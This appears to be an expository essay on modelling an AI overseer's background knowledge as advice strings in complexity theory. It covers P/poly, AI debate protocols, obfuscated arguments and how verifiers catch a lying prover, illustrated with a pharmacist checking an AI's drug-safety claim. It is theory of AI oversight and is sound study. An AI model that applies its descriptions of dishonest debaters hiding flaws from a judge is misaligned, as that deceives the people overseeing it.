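# Nonuniform advice as a model of an evaluator's background knowledge

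## Background: evaluators, AI debate and machines that take advice

In AI safety research, an evaluator is the person or weaker AI model that decides whether an AI system's answer is right. Researchers also call the evaluator a judge, and in proofs a verifier has the same role. For example, an AI system tells a pharmacist that a patient on a blood thinner can safely start a certain antibiotic, and she has to accept or reject the claim while the patient waits.

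She can go wrong in two ways. First, she may lack a fact. If the antibiotic slows the liver enzyme that clears the blood thinner from the body and she never learnt this, she may approve a dangerous combination however carefully she thinks, because neither the claim nor the patient's file contains that fact. A reference book would fix this. Second, she may know every fact of this kind but lack the time to work out what follows from them. Suppose the patient takes eleven medicines. One slows the breakdown of a second, the second changes how the kidneys handle a third, and the safety of the antibiotic depends on the doses and timing of them all. She could derive the answer from what she knows, but the derivation takes several hundred steps and she has five minutes. She needs more time, or someone who can show her which step to look at.

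Scalable oversight is the problem of accurately supervising AI systems whose work evaluators can no longer check efficiently. Theoretical work on this problem models the evaluator as a polynomial-time machine, a computer whose running time can grow only moderately with the length of the question, because proving what a weak evaluator can check requires stating exactly how weak it is.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe the usual setting, in which a weak verifier, human or machine, oversees a powerful AI model that it has no grounds to trust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a model that learns to write legal contracts. Every passage must be right by human judgment, but it is impractical to have a person read a whole contract closely to produce one training label. *When Honesty is Not Enough in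 AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) modelled such an evaluator mathematically. They proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human rules on the transcript. To study what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human with H, an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that reads a statement and outputs one bit, true or false. They gave the AI systems unlimited computing power, so supervision was the only bottleneck. Alone, H can handle problems that are easy to solve. If an AI system can give H a witness, a supporting string for the particular question, H can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Debate extends this range much further. Irving and his co-authors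 called these arguments "analogies only", because they did not expect any trainable AI system to have the powers that the theorem assumes. Later work, including that of Chen and colleagues, often adds an oracle, a black box that represents human judgment.

The time limit on algorithm H is a fair first model of the pharmacist's five minutes, but H has no separate place for what she learnt in her training. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, a machine can receive a string of "advice" along with the question. This string seems well suited to representing her background knowledge.

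### Problems, programs and circuits

A decision problem is a yes/no question that can be asked about each of infinitely many inputs. "Is this number prime?" is one. "Is this list of medicines safe for this patient?" becomes one once we define what counts as safe and choose a way to write patients and prescriptions as strings of zeros and ones. Complexity theorists identify the problem with the set L of all strings whose correct answer is yes, so "x is in L" means that the answer for x is yes. The input length, written n or |x|, is the number of bits in x.

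An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. The pharmacist's list shows why theorists use this limit. Eleven medicines form 55 pairs and 2,048 combinations of any size, while forty form 780 pairs and more than a trillion combinations. A procedure that checks every pair stays feasible as the list grows, but one that checks every combination soon does not. The limit is crude, since n¹⁰⁰ also counts as polynomial, but it does not depend on the make of the computer, and theorists can prove things about it.

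A uniform program is one finite text that handles inputs of every length. Nearly all ordinary software is uniform. For example, the same code can sort ten names or ten million. The Turing machine is the mathematical version of such a program, and P is the class of decision problems that some Turing machine decides in polynomial time.

In *Circuits*, a draft chapter of their textbook on complexity theory, Arora and Barak (2006) define a Boolean circuit as a diagram without loops, in which wires lead from n input bits through gates to an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. For example, a circuit can test whether two bits differ by computing (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), which takes four gates. A circuit's size is its number of nodes, which measures how much computation the circuit uses,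 as the number of steps does for a program.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so deciding a problem whose inputs come in every length takes a circuit family, an infinite sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … with one circuit for each length. The definition does not require these circuits to be related. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a post on a complexity theory blog, notes that "C27 may have no relation whatsoever to C28". Theorists call computation nonuniform when each input length may have its own algorithm.

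The class P/poly consists of the decision problems that have circuit families of polynomial size, meaning that the circuit for inputs of length n has at most n^k nodes for some fixed k. Without this limit, the class would contain every decision problem, because the circuit for length n could store the answers to all 2ⁿ possible inputs. Such a circuit has a size of around n times 2ⁿ, and for 100-bit inputs its table would have about 10³⁰ entries.

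### Advice strings

The second definition of P/poly keeps the Turing machine and gives it something extra to read. A problem L is in P/poly if there are a polynomial-time Turing machine M and a sequence of strings a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, where the length of a_n is at most some polynomial in n, such that for every input x

x is in L exactly when M(x, a_|x|) accepts.

The string a_n is the advice for length n. The program M is one finite text that stays the same for every length, while the advice can change with n. All 2ⁿ inputs of length n share the same advice, so it cannot be tailored to a particular input. A witness, by contrast, belongs to one input, and the machine has to check it because it comes from a party that may be lying. The machine doesn't have to check advice, because advice is correct by definition. If some a_n led M to a wrong answer on even one input of length n, the sequence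 would fail the condition and would not count as advice for L.

The definition also leaves open where the advice strings come from, requiring only that they exist. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Circuits and Karp-Lipton* (2016) state that the function from n to its advice string may be any function, including one that no computer could calculate. They also explain that, in the name of the class, the part before the slash gives the machine's running time and the part after it gives the length of its advice.

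Both definitions describe the same set of problems. To convert circuits into advice, let a_n be a description of the circuit C_n. A circuit with s nodes can be described in roughly s² bits, so the advice has polynomial length, and M can evaluate the gates in order and return the output.

The other direction starts from a machine M with advice. On inputs of length n, M runs for at most a polynomial number of steps, and each step affects only a constant number of memory cells, so a small block of gates can compute the outcome of each step from the outcomes of a few earlier ones. (Arora and Barak first rearrange M so that the places where it reads and writes do not depend on the input. This squares the running time at worst, and it lets the same wiring work for all inputs.) Together, the blocks form a circuit D_n of polynomial size that gives the same result as M on every pair of input and advice.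 Fixing the advice wires to the bits of a_n, which is called hardwiring, leaves a circuit C_n that takes only the bits of x as input and decides L at length n.

The circuits lose their extra power if a single Turing machine must be able to print C_n in polynomial time when given a row of n ones. According to the same MIT notes, the problems that have such circuit families are exactly the problems in P. Bun (2023), in *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes*, writes that in a sense the only difference between efficient Turing machines and small circuits is whether some fast procedure can produce the circuits.

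### One bit that no program can supply

If advice may come from any source, it can carry information that no algorithm could produce. The standard example uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in all cases, however long it runs. Such problems are called undecidable.

*A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, a handout for an MIT course on cryptography, recasts the halting problem so that each input length carries a single yes/no fact. Every program, together with its input, can be coded as a whole number n. The new problem contains the string of n ones if the program with code n halts on its input, and it contains no other strings. Any string containing a zero gets the answer no, so only one string of each length is in doubt. The problem is still undecidable,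 because anyone with a solver for it could determine whether a given program halts on its input by working out the code n and running the solver on n ones. The string of ones would be extremely long, but this doesn't matter because undecidability doesn't depend on running time.

A machine with advice can decide this problem. Let the advice bit a_n be 1 if the program with code n halts and 0 if it does not. On an input of length n, the machine rejects if any symbol is not a one, and otherwise outputs a_n. This takes one bit of advice per input length and no more work than reading the input. The same construction turns any list of yes/no facts, one per length, into a decision problem in P/poly, even if no program can generate the list.

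In the pharmacy, this would be a cabinet with one card for each possible question length. The pharmacist counts the symbols in the question, pulls out the card for that length and reads "yes" or "no". Every card is correct, although no procedure could have written all of them.

The same handout describes the oddity in terms of infinities. There are only countably many Turing machines, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but uncountably many sequences of advice. Almost all of the sequences the definition allows therefore cannot be printed by any program.

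Cryptographers nonetheless use this model routinely, because an attacker may spend years preparing to attack a widely used system and then break each message quickly. The handout cites an attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a common method for two computers to agree on a secret key. Where many computers relied on the same fixed prime number, attackers could do most of the calculation once for that prime and reuse the result against every later exchange. Advice is a simple model of such preparation, and it is generous to the attacker. A scheme that withstands every attacker with polynomial-length advice also withstands every attacker who computed something of that length in advance, so the cryptographer does not have to guess how long the preparation took.

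### What Karp and Lipton wanted advice for

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced machines with advice to compare programs with circuits. *Some Connections between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes* (Karp and Lipton, 1980) and *Turing machines that take advice* (Lipton and Karp, 1982) examine a possibility that the question of P versus NP leaves open. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short witnesses that a machine can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no uniform program decides satisfiability in polynomial time. Even then, there might be a short, fast program for each length of formula, with no common method behind them. Satisfiability would be hard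 in theory, but anyone who had the right program for formulas of 100,000 variables could solve all formulas of that size. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to search for such a circuit.

Karp and Lipton proved that if every problem in NP had polynomial-size circuits, then the polynomial hierarchy, which is defined by uniform computation, would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy starts with P and NP, and its higher levels add alternations of "there is" and "for all", as in asking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. Most theorists expect each level to contain problems that the levels below it lack. The theorem is therefore evidence that polynomial-length advice does not make the problems in NP easy, although advice of the same length makes an undecidable problem easy.

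The evidence is still conditional. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, treated P versus NP as open on 28 November 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs about a related problem. A proof that NP lies outside P/poly would show that P ≠ NP, because P/poly contains P. That prospect was much of the reason researchers first took up circuits. The definition of advice met some resistance, and *Favorite Theorems* calls it "general (though controversial)".

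Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have since used advice in the theory of oversight. *Debate is efficient with your time* studies how few bits of a debate a judge needs to read, and its main theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that a machine can decide with polynomial memory and polynomial-length advice. In one half of the proof, the advice is a look-up table that specifies which bit the judge reads next and how the judge rules at the end. This advice contains the judge's whole procedure, so it is quite different from background knowledge such as the contents of pharmacology textbooks.

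Yet the textbooks resemble an advice string in that they were on the shelf before the patient came in, are the same for every patient, and can hold only so much. Her five minutes correspond to the bound on the machine's running time. An evaluator modelled in this way has two separate parameters, the length of the advice and the number of steps, and each of her two failures seems to correspond to one of them. The open question is whether the advice string really captures what an evaluator knows and the running time how far the evaluator can reason, so that the line between missing knowledge and limited reasoning is the same as the line between nonuniform and uniform computation.

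## Choosing where the evaluator's knowledge goes in the model

The pharmacist may never have learnt that the antibiotic slows a liver enzyme. To show what happens then, a model of her needs a place where that fact would be if she knew it. A modeller could put the fact in the advice string, write it into the machine's program, leave the AI system to supply it as a witness, or put it in an oracle that the machine queries. Nearly all recent theory of debate uses the oracle. The choice affects what researchers can prove and whether the model can represent her ignorance at all.

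### One fact in four places

The modeller can write the fact into the program M as a line of the pharmacist's procedure that rejects this antibiotic for any patient on this blood thinner. That line stays the same however long the question is. The program is a finite text, so it holds a fixed number of such facts, and adding one more makes it slightly longer but leaves the machine uniform. Knowing or lacking a single fact therefore does not make one pharmacist nonuniform and another uniform.

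Modeled as advice, the fact is like an entry in a reference book that has a separate edition for each question length. If the advice for an n-bit question can be n² bits long, a 1,000-bit question can come with a million bits of advice, or about 125,000 characters of text, and the machine has time to read all of it.

A witness comes from the AI system that the pharmacist is supposed to check. For the patient with eleven medicines, the system could write out the derivation, and the pharmacist would only have to confirm the steps. But if the system writes that the antibiotic does not affect the enzyme, she knows nothing that contradicts the claim and has no way to test it. So a witness can replace reasoning she has no time for, but it cannot safely supply a fact she cannot check.

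We can instead model the pharmacist as an oracle, which the machine consults as it reviews prescriptions. The machine writes down a narrow question z, such as whether this antibiotic slows the breakdown of this blood thinner, and receives a one-bit answer, O(z), in a single step. The function O contains both her knowledge and her judgment, and how she reaches the answer is hidden.

| Place | Does it depend on the question? | Can it be false? | How much can it hold? | Who can read it? |
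|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No, and not on its length either | Not within the model: a program with a wrong line decides a different problem | A fixed number of bits | Anyone who has the code |
| Advice | Only on its length | No, by definition | A polynomial number of bits for each length | The machine, from beginning to end, and the AI systems if the modeller allows it |
| Witness | Yes | Yes, so the machine has to check it | A polynomial number of bits for each question | The machine and any opposing debater |
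| Oracle | The function is the same for all questions, but each answer depends on the query | Usually not: its answers define what is correct | Up to 2ⁿ bits for queries of n bits | Nobody as a whole, only one answer per query |

A machine can use several of these places at once. *Linear Certificates for Membership Comparability, Quadratic Barriers for Selectors* (2026), a work of pure complexity theory, describes one that reads both advice and a witness. The advice has exactly 3n + 5 bits and the witness exactly 5n + 12, so a 100-bit question comes with 305 bits of advice and up to 512 bits of witness. The theorem promises correct answers for one designated sequence of advice strings. With that advice in place, no false witness can make the machine accept a wrong answer. The machine also rejects advice in the wrong format, but it has no protection against advice that is well formed and wrong.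 (What to do when an AI system writes the advice is a separate problem, which belongs with the question of who the author is.)

Some alignment research uses "advice" for a string that belongs to a single input, so readers need to check which kind of string is meant. *a computational no coincidence principle*, a post on a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an algorithm that receives a circuit C and "an advice string π". For every circuit with a certain surprising property, some π should make the algorithm accept, while for 99% of random circuits no π should do so. Because π can differ from circuit to circuit and the algorithm can't assume it is correct, π is a witness in standard terms. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, keeps the same wording. In its research agenda, ARC also uses "advice" for structure that researchers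 find in a particular AI model during training and use to estimate that model's behavior. This too is information about a single object, and theorems about P/poly don't apply to it.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei had modelled the judge as an algorithm. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, used an oracle instead. Their main example is the legal contract that Chen and colleagues later borrowed. Nobody can write code for the judgment that such a contract requires. An oracle is a suitable model of that judgment because a machine can use it only by querying it, and a theorist can count the queries.

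In the model, a Turing machine M stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language. The oracle O stands for human judgment and other outside feedback, such as search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. The two AI debaters may also query O, but only the verifier's queries count as human effort, because they take up an actual person's time. When a debater queries O, it is predicting from its training what a person would answer.

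Suppose the instructions for reviewing a prescription require a judgment on each of the 55 pairs among eleven medicines. In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of the procedure, including a predicted answer for each pair. Debater B names one entry as wrong, and the verifier asks the pharmacist only about that entry. Every challenge fails if A's record is accurate, but if it contains an error that affects the result, an honest B can find and name it. The pharmacist answers one question instead of 55, and would still answer only one if the procedure required millions of judgments.

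The general theorem covers any computation that takes T steps and uses S cells of memory. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, the verifier needs on the order of S log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on both the honest debater and the verifier.

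The drawback is that A has to write out an argument in steps that a person could judge, and for a hard problem that argument may be far too long. Recursive debate would avoid this by splitting a claim into subclaims and examining only one of them further. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

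*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that first appeared in 2025; the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover then has to pick one subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. A prover who has hidden a flaw that even the prover cannot find has no probability to attack, and loses. The protocol requires a stability condition, which says that the original claim must not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. As before, the judge is an oracle, and the aim is to query it rarely.

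In one example, two AI systems argue about a large change to a program until the dispute comes down to which version of a software library is in use, and a person looks it up. The version is a matter of factual knowledge, but the model counts the lookup as one query to human judgment, just as it would count a subtle decision about whether the code is well designed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how many queries this kind of recursive dispute requires. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and debater Alice lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least about a quarter of the papers on her list don't support it, so her opponent Bob can check one at random and catch her about one time in four. If she lists only 50, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

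This depends on fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice loses at once if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. With d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run, so about ρᵈ runs are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For three levels of 99 papers each and ρ = 4, ρᵈ is 64, whereas a full search would visit 970,299 papers. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol with only black-box access needs at least about ρᵈ queries for such a dispute. The pharmacist's question is like the second case, because a prescription is safe only if all 55 pairs are safe. Its ρ is therefore 55, and random sampling saves no work.

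According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on PSPACE/poly is a partial exception, and it bears on what an evaluator with advice can decide by judging between two debaters.

Counting queries measures how much of the evaluator's time a protocol uses, but not whether she is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the oracle models treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Suppose the pharmacist has never learnt about the enzyme and answers "no" when the procedure asks whether the antibiotic slows it. In these models "no" is then the correct answer, so a debater who argues for the truth loses, and the models have no way to represent her ignorance. The paper instead makes the human the verifier and lets her make mistakes, with separate limits on how often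 a check passes a false claim and how often she carries out a check incorrectly.

One extension of the oracle model represents ignorance by adding a second oracle for what the AI debaters know and a third possible answer, "I don't know". A question that the AI oracle answers and the human oracle does not is a gap in the evaluator's knowledge. But the extension assumes that a program with access to the human oracle alone could reproduce every answer of the AI oracle, given enough steps. This treats every missing fact as reasoning the evaluator has not yet done, so she could always derive the enzyme's behaviour from her own judgments if she had the time.

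### Why results should survive a black box

Theorists also use an oracle because they want theorems that relativise, meaning theorems that remain true when all parties can query the same black box, whatever it contains. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, because we can ask people questions but cannot inspect the circuit that produces their answers. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, and that a theorem about every possible black box covers those too.

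The requirement rules out the best-known theorem in the area, IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. The theorem states that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory. The verifier sends random challenges, and a lying prover succeeds only with small probability. If this held for human judges, one AI system would be enough, without a debate.

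The proof rewrites logic as arithmetic. It starts from a formula with a chain of "there is" and "for all" in front, and replaces x AND y with xy, NOT x with 1 − x, and x OR y with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). When the variables are 0 or 1, the arithmetic gives the same answers as the logic. But the variables can also take other values in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements where you can add, multiply and divide. For example, the remainders after division by 101 form a finite field, in which the OR expression equals 38 when x = 17 and y = 5. The number 38 has no meaning as a truth value, but the verifier needs such numbers to detect false claims.

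In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable that is supposed to summarise the rest of the formula, and the verifier replaces the variable with a random field element. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so in a large field a false summary almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random point. The prover then has to defend that wrong value in the next round. At the end, the verifier evaluates the formula at the random elements it picked and finds the mismatch.

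If the formula includes a call to the pharmacist, this last step fails. She can answer when x = 1 means that the patient's kidneys are healthy and x = 0 means that they are not, but she has no answer for x = 17, and nobody can compute one without code for her judgment. The failure also extends beyond this proof, because if the oracle's answers are chosen at random, then with probability one there are problems in PSPACE relative to that oracle that no single prover can prove to the verifier.

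Two competing provers avoid the difficulty, because the chain of "there is" and "for all" already describes a game. One debater chooses the values after each "there is", the other chooses those after each "for all", and the judge evaluates the formula once at the end. All the values are ordinary zeros and ones, so the pharmacist can answer every question she is asked. Debate therefore still reaches PSPACE when everyone has access to the same oracle.

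The Institute's team offers its requirement as a rule of thumb, and later work has found ways to keep a single prover. One is to allow only robust computations, which Chen and colleagues define as those whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If the prover can cheat only by making at least 5% of the answers false, a verifier who checks 60 at random has less than a 5% chance of missing every false one. Guan and colleagues reduced the verifier's work further by returning the AI system to an earlier saved state between questions, so that its answers cannot depend on what the verifier has asked since that state was saved. In their experiment, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries for computations that contained up to 67 million.

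Some restriction is unavoidable, because a verifier cannot efficiently check a computation whose result depends on every one of many arbitrary oracle answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) says that researchers had so far avoided this limit by assuming either an honest opponent or a robust computation. The pharmacist's check of 55 pairs is not robust, since one missed interaction is enough to harm the patient, so the argument for a second debater still applies to her.

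### What changes with advice

The length of an advice string measures how much the evaluator knows, but an oracle has no comparable number. A question of 40 characters takes 320 bits, and a function that assigns a one-bit answer to every 320-bit string contains up to 2³²⁰ bits, or about 10⁹⁶. The model counts how many entries the evaluator reads from this table, but not the size of the table. A theorem that uses ten queries to the oracle O therefore applies equally to a pharmacist who has learnt one textbook and to one who has learnt a million. To compare them, we would have to replace O with a different oracle, and the number of queries does not measure how much the two oracles differ.

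An advice string can also generate an oracle. *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (2010) writes V[a] for the set of inputs that a machine V accepts given the advice strings a, and lets another machine query that set. Only a small fraction of possible oracles can arise this way. For 20-bit queries there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables of answers, but V with 400 bits of advice can produce at most 2^400 of them.

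This affects Li and colleagues' lower bound. They take a checker that makes too few queries, find a set of answers it rarely queries, and reverse those answers so that the correct verdict changes without the checker detecting it. The proof works only if any such set can be reversed. If the answers come from V and a short string, most of the altered tables correspond to no string, and a checker that has the string and the program can compute every answer without a query, though this may take a long time. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but leave open whether some weaker relaxation of the black box would allow better protocols. One such relaxation would be to make the evaluator's knowledge readable while keeping her judgment hidden, though nobody has yet shown that this helps with the recursive disputes they study.

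Modelling the judge's knowledge as a known advice string helps with the single-prover proof. If the judge is a known program M with a known string a_n, then the bits of a_n are constants in the formula, and the verifier can evaluate the formula at other values, such as 17 and 5, as easily as at 0 and 1. One untrusted AI system is then enough, and the objection about relativisation applies only to any part of the judge that remains a black box.

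Chen and colleagues use the related fact that any table of N bits can be extended to a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the table on zeros and ones and also has values at the other field elements. With this polynomial as its oracle, the verifier in their protocol needs only one query, but the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. Computing one of the extra values directly takes about as many steps as the table has entries, which is feasible for a reference book but far from feasible for a table of 2³²⁰ bits.

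A recent argument about where AI systems get their advantage also supports giving knowledge a separate place in the model. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think that an AI system is likely to surpass people less through computation than through learning facts they don't know. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If the thesis is true, no AI system is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learnt regularities in the instances found in nature.

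The argument is persuasive for exponential gaps, but it hardly applies to smaller ones. If a system does in a second what would take the pharmacist a year, the difference doesn't count as an advantage in polynomial-time terms, yet she still cannot check the system's work in five minutes. Both exponential and smaller advantages matter in practice, which is a reason to keep two separate quantities in the model.

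Lechner and colleagues model the judge without advice, as an unknown function that the debaters have to learn from its verdicts. This changes the last column of the table, since earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides. It also means that wrong verdicts can multiply the learner's mistakes. For every constant d above 1, the paper constructs a case in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge can be wrong k times.

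The oracle remains the better model for studying how to use an expert's time. It requires no theory of how she thinks, and it covers experience she could never write down, such as recognising that a patient looks unwell. Advice is better for studying what she would get right if she knew more, but it requires an explicit program for her reasoning, and nobody has such a program for a person. It also assumes that everything in the advice string is true, including any labelled examples she is supposed to generalise from.

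A modeller can combine advice and an oracle by letting a machine with oracle O read both the question x and the advice string for x's length. The advice contains the pharmacology textbook, and O represents the evaluator's judgment. Learning about the enzyme then changes the advice but not O, while a longer consultation allows more steps and more queries to O.

This separation works only if O contains no pharmacology. Otherwise the machine could query O about the enzyme, and the textbook would be redundant. The modeller can restrict O to questions that include all the relevant facts, such as whether a conclusion follows from a page that the machine copies into the query. The definition of an oracle does not impose this restriction, so the modeller has to add it and justify it for the evaluator being modelled.

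## Choosing what grows: one fixed evaluator or a series of evaluators

The most serious mismatch between advice and background knowledge is that advice depends on the length of the question. A machine with advice can outdo an ordinary program only because its advice strings keep changing as the questions get longer, but a real pharmacist uses the same memory and books for questions of every length. A faithful model of her would therefore use one fixed string, and the nonuniformity would disappear.

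### One evaluator is a uniform machine

Let s be a finite string that encodes everything the pharmacist knows, and suppose that a polynomial-time machine M, given s, decides some problem correctly at every input length. A machine M′ with s stored in its program can decide the same problem without advice. On input x, M′ writes s next to x and then runs M. Writing s takes the same number of steps for every input, so M′ still runs in polynomial time, and the problem is in P. Conversely, a machine for a problem in P can ignore whatever string it receives. Polynomial-time machines given one fixed string therefore decide exactly the problems in P, however long the string is.

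The argument also covers an evaluator who learns for a while and then stops. If the string changes only up to length N, M′ can contain all the strings and pick the right one for the input's length. Advice adds power only if it keeps changing at ever greater lengths. It doesn't have to get longer. In the halting example from *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, one bit per length is enough, because no program can compute all the bits. Advice that does get longer may still add no power. For example, a list of the primes up to n grows with n, but the machine could compute it itself in polynomial time.

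Real evaluators also face only finitely many questions, and every finite set of questions is in P, because a program can store each question with its right answer and look it up. Such a program exists even for deciding whether each of the first million computer programs halts, although nobody may ever know which list of answers is correct. *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) describes the use of such finite tables as the main difficulty in saying what makes a single question hard.

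So membership in P or P/poly cannot distinguish the pharmacist who has learnt about the liver enzyme from the one who hasn't. It also cannot distinguish five minutes from five hours, since both are fixed numbers of steps.

### Scaling limits and resource limits

Alignment researchers argued about this in 2020. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extended Irving et al.'s analysis of debate to other ways of training AI systems. It assumed a human H who can solve exactly the problems in P, and AI models with unlimited computing power. A training scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for each problem in the class, H has some strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly.

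By this measure, training a model to imitate H reaches only P, while debate reaches PSPACE. Hubinger also analysed imitative amplification, which trains a model to predict what H would answer with the model's help. In his proof, H receives a description of a Turing machine's current state, carries out one step and asks the model about the next state. An optimal model gives the answer H would give, so the chain of questions covers the whole computation. If H can also use pointers to texts too long to read, the scheme reaches every problem that a program can decide. H's strategy can differ from problem to problem, so H stands for whichever fast program the problem needs, and the proof doesn't depend on what any particular person knows.

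One commenter objected that people are not like H: "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits." The commenter could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses (though satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP) but could not multiply a trillion numbers together (though multiplication is in P). Another commenter added that a laptop is, strictly speaking, only a finite-state machine, because its memory is fixed.

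A further objection was that a task can be in P even if nobody knows how to find a polynomial-time algorithm for it. For example, a program with a proof of Fermat's last theorem written into it can ignore its input and print the proof in constant time. This task was therefore in P throughout the more than 350 years it took mathematicians to find a proof. The stored proof is knowledge in the same sense as the string s. Anyone who has it can print it at once, but the task's complexity class doesn't depend on whether anyone has it.

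Hubinger replied that people could disagree about what the proofs mean in practice, but that one could reasonably read them as something like analogies that help researchers grasp how powerful the schemes are in theory. Another participant used the proofs to see how a scheme is meant to outperform a human, and preferred the original debate proof because debate works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also a reason to expect honest debaters to do well in practice. Nobody in the discussion expected real systems to simulate Turing machines one step at a time.

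The reply is convincing for debate, because the mechanism also works at a fixed size. A game of 20 moves with two options at each move has 1,048,576 possible lines of play, and the judge has to assess only the one that the debaters follow. The advice model doesn't work at a fixed size, because the string becomes part of the program and the theorem no longer distinguishes a person who knows a lot from one who knows little. So anyone who models knowledge as advice has to say what in the world gets larger.

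### Reading the series as growing libraries

The evaluators in the series could be different people and institutions. A pharmacist with a handbook handles short questions, a hospital team with a database handles long case files, and a national regulator with an archive handles applications that run to thousands of pages. The program M is the working method they share, and a_n is the library available for questions of length n. P/poly lets the library grow as a fixed power of the question length. If that power is 2, the library for a question ten times as long can be a hundred times as large.

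Whether a real library stays within this limit depends on how the modeller encodes the questions. Suppose the library stores one bit for each pair of drugs in a catalogue, and a question names two drugs by their catalogue numbers. A catalogue of 1,024 drugs then gives 20-bit questions and 523,776 pairs, while one of 4,096 drugs gives 24-bit questions and 8,386,560 pairs. Adding four bits to the question makes the library about sixteen times as large, so the library grows exponentially with question length and is too long to be polynomial advice.

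Now suppose the question is a medication chart with one box for every drug in the catalogue. With 1,024 drugs, the chart is n = 1,024 bits long, and the same 523,776 bits of interaction data come to about half of n². The library now qualifies as polynomial advice, though it contains the same facts. A claim that an evaluator's knowledge fits in polynomial advice therefore means little until the modeller fixes the encoding.

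Advice also depends on the length of the question, whereas people organise what they know by subject. The pharmacist uses the same fact about the enzyme for a one-line query and for a twenty-page patient file. In the model, the query and the file come with different advice strings, and the definition doesn't require both strings to contain the fact. Questions about blood thinners and eye drops share a string if they have the same number of bits.

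The modeller can easily repair part of this by letting the edition for length n include the advice for all shorter lengths, so that the evaluator never has less knowledge for a longer question. The total stays polynomial. If each length has n² bits of its own, the combined edition for 1,000-bit questions has 333,833,500 bits instead of a million. Subjects are harder to represent. The modeller can treat each one as a separate decision problem with its own advice, but then a question that involves both kidneys and blood thinners doesn't clearly belong to any one problem.

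Any actual series of institutions also ends, and a single program could contain all their libraries. This reading supports a claim about a trend, that the same method will keep working as case files get longer, provided the libraries grow in step. A regulator planning for more complicated applications might want to know that, but it doesn't help determine what one pharmacist can check today.

### Counting bits and steps

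For one fixed evaluator, the modeller can ignore growth and choose a finite set of questions, a number S of stored bits and a number T of steps. The evaluator can handle the set if some string of at most S bits, run on a fixed machine, yields the right answer to every question within T steps. The S bits must hold both her facts and her procedures. With these finite limits, a missing fact or an extra hour makes a measurable difference.

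One simple benchmark is a table of the answers to all n-bit yes/no questions, which takes 2ⁿ bits. How long could the questions be if a person memorised such a table?

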